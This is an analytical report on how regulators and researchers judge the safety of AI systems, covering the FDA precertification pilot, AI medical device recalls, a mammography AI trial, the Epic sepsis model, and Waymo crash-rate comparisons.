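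| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Level 1 companies could sell certain lower-risk software without review, and level 2 companies could also sell certain moderate-risk software without it. Everything else would go through a streamlined review. The company would submit information about the particular product, such as its clinical performance, and reviewers would rely on the appraisal for the rest.

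Once the product was on sale, the company would monitor it and send the FDA regular summaries of its indicators, perhaps every quarter. The FDA did not plan to publish them. A recurring safety problem, a merger, or a move into a new area of medicine could trigger a new appraisal. The program would therefore have accepted process evidence before release and checked it afterwards against the product's record in use. If an appraisal was wrong, patients could be harmed before the monitoring revealed the mistake.

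### Comparing mock applications with normal review

The FDA (2019) planned to test the model before using it, by checking whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together gave reviewers as good a basis for a decision as a normal submission did.

The FDA first tested streamlined review on submissions it had already reviewed. Staff extracted the parts that a company would still have to submit under the streamlined process and added a mock appraisal summary. Experienced reviewers then judged whether they could reach a decision from this smaller package. In a mid-2019 update, the FDA reported that they generally could.

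This result is weaker than it sounds, because the staff had based the mock summary on visits to pilot companies and on public comments, not on an appraisal of the company behind each device. The exercise could show whether the package contained the right kinds of information, but not whether a good appraisal predicts a good device.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), was also less favorable about the summaries, finding that high-level ones raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. The FDA concluded that reviewers should get either a short statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further review, or a detailed report, which they would examine in depth.

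The FDA also ran tests with new products. Participating companies went through an appraisal and filed a normal submission. Staff built a mock streamlined package from these materials and gave it to an independent review team, with the rest of the submission masked. If the team found a gap, it could ask to see a specific masked part. The FDA based its official decision on the full submission, so the experiment did not expose patients to extra risk.

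In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that the appraisals gave reviewers useful context. But reviewers varied in which masked material they needed to reach an outcome comparable to normal review. They also found it essential to have documents showing that a product's clinical evaluation and performance matched its intended use. In the data that companies collected after release, staff found many measures of user experience and of how quickly companies dealt with safety risks, but had more trouble finding measures of whether the software improved patients' health.

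The test plan set a weak standard for success. The FDA would consider the model confirmed "when the program framework remains static over multiple premarket submissions". A framework could stop changing even if it let bad products through. A better test would have included devices with known faults, so that the FDA could count how many each kind of review caught. For the next round, the FDA planned to use submissions it had already authorized. Those could show whether the new model would also approve those devices, but not how often it would approve a device that the FDA should refuse.

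### What failed as evidence and what the law prevented

The FDA collected 250 performance indicators and metrics from the pilot companies, a public workshop, public comments and the literature. It sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version of the software). Many overlapped because companies used different words and formulas for similar things.

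The FDA found that indicators of whether a company's processes worked, and kept working, were more informative than the written procedures alone. Companies varied in maturity. Some could show that they had followed their documented procedures. Others could show that they tracked indicators to support the safety of their devices, and the most mature could point to specific times when they had improved a device because of an indicator.

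Unlike a written complaints procedure, a company's complaint rate (complaints divided by units sold) is partly outcome evidence, because it depends on how the products behave. Still, the finding is based on what FDA staff considered useful during appraisals. They did not check whether companies with better indicators later had fewer injuries or recalls. A low complaint rate could also mean that users had no easy way to complain or did not notice errors.

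The most important negative finding was that appraisals could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for every moderate-risk device. This wording allows that an appraisal might be enough for some of them, but the FDA could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which it could rely on an appraisal alone. It thought a future program could still use appraisals to reduce the number of device reviews and limit the rest to clinical performance, cybersecurity and other matters that an appraisal could not reveal.

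Clinical performance is hard to judge from an appraisal of the company. A company with excellent coding practices might make a heart-rhythm app and a depression app that both run reliably. But either app could still correctly implement the wrong requirement, as the 737 MAX software did. Reviewers would need separate evidence that the first app detects dangerous rhythms and that the second helps people with depression.

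Some of the pilot's other problems were legal. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects the same information from ten or more parties, and the FDA cited this law to explain why the pilot had only nine participants. The FDA also could not make participants provide information beyond what existing law required. They volunteered much of it, but the FDA had trouble combining what they provided into consistent methods.

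In a third document from January 2019, the FDA said it would use the De Novo pathway to run the pilot under existing law, because the special controls for a new device type could include parts of the appraisal. But few of the nine companies' products were suitable, and any special controls would also have applied to later devices of the same type, including those from companies that had never joined the pilot. The FDA decided that the working model was not practical under its existing powers.

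A new law could have solved these problems, and a larger pilot might have produced better evidence. But no law could have made an appraisal of a company informative about whether a particular app diagnoses correctly. The law also did not stop the FDA from choosing its appraisal criteria in advance. The FDA deliberately left them open at first to avoid constraining the design too early, and later acknowledged that the resulting appraisals were not specific enough to inform regulatory decisions.

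One of the three premises the final report lists for the appraisals is that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate development processes "results in high quality, safe, and effective medical device software". The whole program depended on this claim, but the pilot did not test it. The test plan came close to proposing a test when it noted that a high correlation between a company's excellence and that of its individual products would support using appraisals. The final report does not give such a correlation.

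Nine companies would also have been too few to show whether excellent appraisals predict safe products. If the FDA had appraised all nine as excellent and none had gone on to release an unsafe product, up to about 28% of similar companies could still release unsafe products, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That figure assumes a random sample, but the FDA selected the nine from volunteers. The FDA would also have needed companies with poor appraisals for comparison. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter found that more mature processes go with fewer software defects, which gives some support to the premise that good developers make safe products, but a program with few defects can still give bad medical advice.

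### Critics and the FDA's replies

Critics questioned the program's legal basis from early on. At least one medical technology group argued that the FDA should get approval from Congress before launching it, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*. Public commenters also asked whether the FDA needed to write new regulations. Bakul Patel, who led the agency's digital health work, told RAPS (2018), the publication of a society for regulatory professionals, that the agency aimed to have a version ready for testing under existing law in 2019.

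In 2019 the FDA adviser Marisa Cruz told MedTech Dive that the agency would eventually need new powers, but wanted a clear result from its tests before asking Congress for them. That sequence was reasonable in principle, but it left the FDA stuck, because lacking those powers was part of the reason it could not get a clear result.

Others complained that the proposal was too vague to judge. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, wrote in *How many companies stand to benefit from the FDA Pre-Cert program?* that version 1.0 of the working model was about 70% of a complete proposal and lacked many of the details needed to understand how the program would work. The FDA responded to questions of this kind in *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions*, saying that it was still building the program and was not authorizing any products through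 it. It also promised in the working model that products from precertified companies would have to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as any others.

That promise left open whether the FDA could tell if they met it. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, had worried that the agency might not be able to validate the program. After the pilot ended, she suggested in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) that the FDA may instead have shown that class II devices need premarket review, even when the company has passed an appraisal stricter than the normal quality rules. She also pointed out that a detailed appraisal report could take as much work as the documents it was meant to replace, and that the FDA had asked for a new law without detailing what it should contain.

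Industry speakers at a 2022 conference were largely positive about their experience of the pilot, according to RAPS's *MedCon*. They may well have found the FDA easier to work with, but participants also stood to get products to market faster, so their favorable view is weak evidence that the program would have protected patients.

### Attempts to revive the idea

Steve Silverman, the former head of device compliance at the FDA, has argued for bringing precertification back with more support from Congress. In *Digital Health Precertification*, he concedes that the pilot made little impression.

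The radiology AI company Harrison.ai came closest to reviving the idea in October 2025, when it petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of software that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritize disease. A manufacturer that had already obtained a 510(k) clearance would not need another for later products, subject to conditions. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Harrison.ai argued that the US process is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing AI, so companies offer American hospitals only part of what they sell elsewhere. This was a simpler test than the excellence appraisal, since the FDA would rely on one past clearance instead of examining the company.

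Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover new products, including ones with novel designs or data sources, and not just small changes to old ones. The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, because a clearance shows that one device met the standard by comparison with another, not that the manufacturer is good at the processes behind the device or that those processes would suit its next one.

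The FDA had some evidence for this. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency looked at every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put each one on hold during review, partly because of problems with the methods or results of performance testing. In many cases the manufacturer already had an authorization for similar software. Every submission had such problems, so a past authorization did not help predict which ones would be free of them.

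This is more direct evidence on whether a company's record can replace review of its next product than anything in the precertification pilot. It is limited, though, because the FDA eventually cleared all of these devices, and a hold does not mean a device would have hurt anyone. Experienced companies might also have had fewer or smaller problems, which a count of holds would miss.

The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective, but the FDA disagreed. When software marks a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot know whether it is right without a biopsy. The FDA therefore could not rely on monitoring after release to make up for a missing review. Manufacturers would also have decided for themselves how much monitoring the risk justified, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate their plans.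 The agency instead recommended predetermined change control plans, in which it approves a manufacturer's planned changes to a particular device in advance.

Another pilot, TEMPO, lets selected companies supply digital health devices that the FDA has not authorized. The companies must take part in a Medicare payment program, and the FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements against them. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) compares TEMPO's small size to that of the precertification pilot. According to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward* (2025), the FDA expected to choose up to 10 manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It has since announced the first participant.

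In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA proposed judging a device by its competency, an approach that borrows from how hospitals and licensing bodies assess doctors. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, a manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in a clinical setting. The device would have to earn the credential that precertification would have given to the company. By November, the paper had drawn more than 500 comments with competing views on what the FDA should do, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

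## AI medical devices: trials, clearances and recalls

The FDA still reviews AI devices one at a time, nearly always through the 510(k) pathway. This pathway doesn't require manufacturers to test a device on patients first, so only some AI devices on the market were studied clinically before sale. Researchers can compare these devices with the rest to see whether evidence gathered before sale predicts how a device fares afterwards.

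### Recalls with and without a clinical study

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database as of November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year, and 8.2% within five years.

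The researchers used the FDA's public summaries to check whether each manufacturer had reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial.

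The actual recall rates come from Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, who followed 903 devices up to the end of August 2024:

| Devices | Number | Recalled | Share recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
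| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

If we count a device as safe when its manufacturer has not recalled it, we can calculate a rough likelihood ratio from these figures. About 57% of the devices that were not recalled had a clinical study, compared with 30% of the recalled ones, which gives a ratio of 1.9. Learning that a device has a study should raise our estimate of its chance of avoiding recall from 95.2% to 97.4%.

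Better clinical studies might provide stronger evidence of safety. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had details of the study's design available. A reviewer who knows only that a study exists has little more than evidence about the development process.

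### Other explanations for the gap

Hardware can overheat or break for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI, and devices that include it had almost six times the recall rate of software alone. If clinical studies made no difference, but 57% of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with 5% of the devices with one, the recall rates would be 7.8% and 2.6%, exactly as in the table. The real difference in hardware use is unlikely to be that large, but a smaller one would still explain part of the gap in recall rates.

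Ren and colleagues adjusted for device type and many other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware and has no reported problems, their model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study (range 1.2 to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6 to 16.8%). The risk without a study is therefore about 1.3 times as high, down from three times before adjustment, and the ranges largely overlap. Ren and colleagues emphasize that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the range is 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link. Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the hazard (1.92 to 10.66).

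The adjusted figures may understate the benefit of clinical studies. With only 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, the researchers chose a method that pulls weak associations toward zero. They also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing leads to wrong outputs, which then lead to recalls, adjusting for those outputs hides some of the harm from poor testing.

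Company size also complicates the comparison. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies probably also sell more units, so faults have more chances to appear and be noticed. Ren's model does not include the type of company, and Lee's does not include whether a device has hardware, so each study's results could reflect the factor it leaves out.

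A device cleared in 2015 has had years longer to fail than one cleared in 2024. Lee's main model accounts for this only by separating devices cleared before 2020 from later ones. Ren's model handles it better because it estimates the time until a recall and adjusts for how long each device has been on sale.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Manufacturers usually start them voluntarily, so a conscientious company may recall a device that a careless one would leave in use. Both studies count recalls without measuring how badly they affected patients, and Lee's leaves out faults that a company fixed through an ordinary software update. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study, 22 had no matching problem report in the American or European databases that the researchers searched.

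The most common problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used them, including in ways the manufacturer had not expected. A study done before sale, with trained staff using the device as intended, could easily miss such problems.

### What a trial of 106,000 women showed

Random assignment deals with most of these difficulties because, apart from the device, the groups differ only by chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

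In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI, and its results do not apply to AI reading mammograms alone.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

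But an accurate test helps a patient only if it changes what happens to her. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the comparison group's 1.76. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

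The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. This result is useful because the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload. The result does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12% as an established reduction. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

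The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared between screenings. So radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have caught some of the other 65, and finding those early may or may not help. Others may grow too slowly to ever make the woman ill, in which case she gets treatment she didn't need. Chance may also account for some. The accuracy figure counts all of these as successes. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, its accuracy would still have risen to 78%.

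The most important outcome is whether fewer women die. Interval cancers are a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the one they care about because it is more common or appears sooner. They are a reasonable surrogate, since a cancer that screening misses has more time to grow. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), though the paper reports these counts only descriptively. But a surrogate can improve without saving lives, for example if treatment works equally well whether doctors find the cancer now or a year later.

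The trial did not measure deaths, which are rarer than interval cancers and take longer to occur. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that studies of later screening rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*. Most AI devices have much less evidence than the one in this trial. The 2026 article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the numbers in its title.

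### The Epic sepsis model: good results that did not transfer

Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually measure a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63.

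At the tested alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and flagged 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Epic's accuracy figure was higher because of how it defined and dated sepsis, not because of a miscalculation. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at about the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came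 after a clinician had already stepped in. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients found the same weakness. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after testing or treatment had begun.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. This time the developer's figures held up:

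| Version | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan |
| 2 (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 227,091 visits at four health systems |

The table exaggerates the improvement because the newer study included emergency visits by many people who soon went home, and they are easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis. On these same visits, version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 still scored higher at every site.

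*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing doctors the scores. Alerts therefore could not prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count toward a diagnosis of sepsis. Such prompting could have inflated the results at the other four systems. The choice of patients made a large difference to the AUROC, which was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Under two other common definitions of sepsis, the overall AUROC was 0.85 and 0.94.

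Version 2 also produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops in the next 12 hours. They set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of cases. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. They did not study whether the model reduces deaths. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1.

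### FDA policy on updates and monitoring

A model that its developer keeps retraining can end up different from the version the FDA reviewed. The agency addresses this by approving planned changes in advance, as it suggested when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. For example, a company might sell software that looks for strokes on brain scans and expect to retrain it every year. Its plan would describe the data it will use, how it will test each new version and what results that version must achieve.

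The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the guidance's recommendations are not binding, and a device changed under a plan must remain safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must make the changes exactly as planned. A plan is stronger evidence than a promise to test carefully because it commits the company in advance to a standard for results. But the company runs the tests itself, and the sepsis model shows how much the result can depend on who chooses the patients and defines success.

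Policy on how to monitor AI devices after release is less settled. The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 that covers this, among other subjects. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device center, said in April 2026 that the agency planned to finalize the guidance, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

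The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, judged by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports these two measures but recommends that the FDA refine them. Certain tools that support clinical decisions would not be subject to this monitoring because the law does not treat them as medical devices, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains.

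Lee and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which a clearance would expire unless the manufacturer produced data confirming that the device works. This would give companies a reason to collect evidence they might otherwise avoid. Someone would also have to decide what counts as confirmation, and a company could still test the device at favorable hospitals or choose a surrogate endpoint that is easy to meet.

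In December 2026 the nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. The month before, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker had said the organization was looking for US hospitals to help develop a method for evaluating these devices, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also urged buyers to decide how they will detect a device's failures and who can take it offline.

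## Driverless cars: what a crash record can and cannot show

US regulators already collect field data on driverless cars, while the FDA is still working out how to gather similar data on medical AI. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Waymo, a robotaxi company, also publishes how far its cars have driven with no human driver inside. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles.

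Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are 3 and 58. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the main question is whether the human benchmark is fair.

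### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They divide the number of vehicles in police crash reports by the miles people drive in the same area, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

The human benchmarks count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because they have to match Waymo's rate, which is the number of Waymo cars in crashes divided by Waymo's miles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Counting crashes gives one per 200 miles, but counting crashed vehicles gives two per 200 miles, or one per 100.

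Waymo then makes two adjustments to the human injury rate. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. It also weights the human rate by where in each city its cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It does not correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks for unreported crashes, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

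### What outside researchers say

In January 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported that several researchers were not convinced that robotaxis are safer. Henry Liu, who leads a vehicle research center at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen an unbiased and transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view. It quotes a defender of the data who agreed that an outside analysis would be more credible but pointed out that nobody else had done one.

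In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines*, an outside analysis that dealt with unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met or might have met this standard. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

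By this count, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgments were subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

The study also provides a check on Waymo's benchmark. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The third column gives the human rates that Teoh and his colleagues found, adjusted with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

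| City | Human rate, IIHS | The same rate divided by 0.68 | Human benchmark, Waymo | Waymo's cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks almost match after the correction. In San Francisco, Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high. Most of this gap probably comes from the weighting by location. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo mostly drove in the crowded city itself. Some adjustment is clearly right, but its size matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 crashes the benchmark predicts. If the correct figure for San Francisco were 1.87, Waymo would have 71% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers instead of 82% fewer, which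 would still be a large improvement.

Another objection is that Waymos often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample, and agree that this lowers the injury rate. But a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

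Waymo's cars might also avoid hitting others but brake so cautiously that others hit them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. That count alone isn't evidence that Waymos brake too cautiously, because people often rear-end human drivers too. In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human drivers, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymos rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did.

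The review includes a crash that Waymo's comparison excludes because it happened on a freeway. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would also exclude the same crash on a city street, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data exclude uninvolved vehicles in the same way, but if robotaxis stop in strange places more often than people do, the comparison will miss some of the harm they cause.

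The public can make these checks only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report miles, and Waymo's US competitors publish little or nothing. A company with a bad crash rate would have less reason to publish, so we can learn little about the others from Waymo's record. IIHS president David Harkey warned in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

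### Why 271 million miles cannot settle the question of deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

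Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. According to Zipper, there had been two by about 127 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco, and the other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's account of the Tempe crash in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was slowing to turn right when a motorcycle hit the car's rear corner. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car hit him.

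Waymo's fatality rate can't be compared directly with the national one, because the national rate counts people who died, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash that a Waymo was part of. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national count goes up by one, although both cars were in a fatal crash. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, compared the two rates and concluded that Waymo was doing worse than average. Waymo had two deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death.

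The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. In the cities and years of that study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. By this measure, Waymo did better than the average human driver. But two crashes in 127 million miles are too few to support either conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true rate runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which includes both human rates.

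Each fatal crash also raises the distance driverless cars must cover to show that they are safer than human drivers. The standard method finds the mileage at which cars with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of having so few fatal crashes. Over that mileage, human drivers would average 3.0 fatal crashes if the driverless cars have had none, 6.3 if they have had two and 7.8 if they have had three.

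| Human rate to match, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no fatal crashes | With two | With three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.09 deaths (2016 calculation) | 275 million | 578 million | 711 million |
| 1.25 deaths (recent US average) | 240 million | 504 million | 620 million |
| 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes (Waymo's cities, no freeways) | 136 million | 286 million | 352 million |

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it had reported three crashes with a serious injury or a death by June 2026. If these include the two known fatal crashes, two or three were fatal, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report on another. If two were fatal, Waymo was 15 million miles short of the 286 million miles in the last row. In August, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after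 being hit by car* (2026). If that was the third fatal crash, the target is now 352 million miles.

Even the human rate in the last row may be too easy to beat. Almost half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes at higher speeds kill more people, so the human death rate on the streets Waymo uses is probably lower. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths.

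Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they can serve as a surrogate for them, much as interval cancers did in the mammography trial. But 95% fewer serious crashes does not necessarily mean 95% fewer deaths. Roughly a tenth of human drivers' serious crashes are fatal, while at least two of Waymo's three appear to have been. With so few crashes, this could easily be chance, but it is a reason to wait for more data.

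### The freeway ban and the problem of new software

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year.

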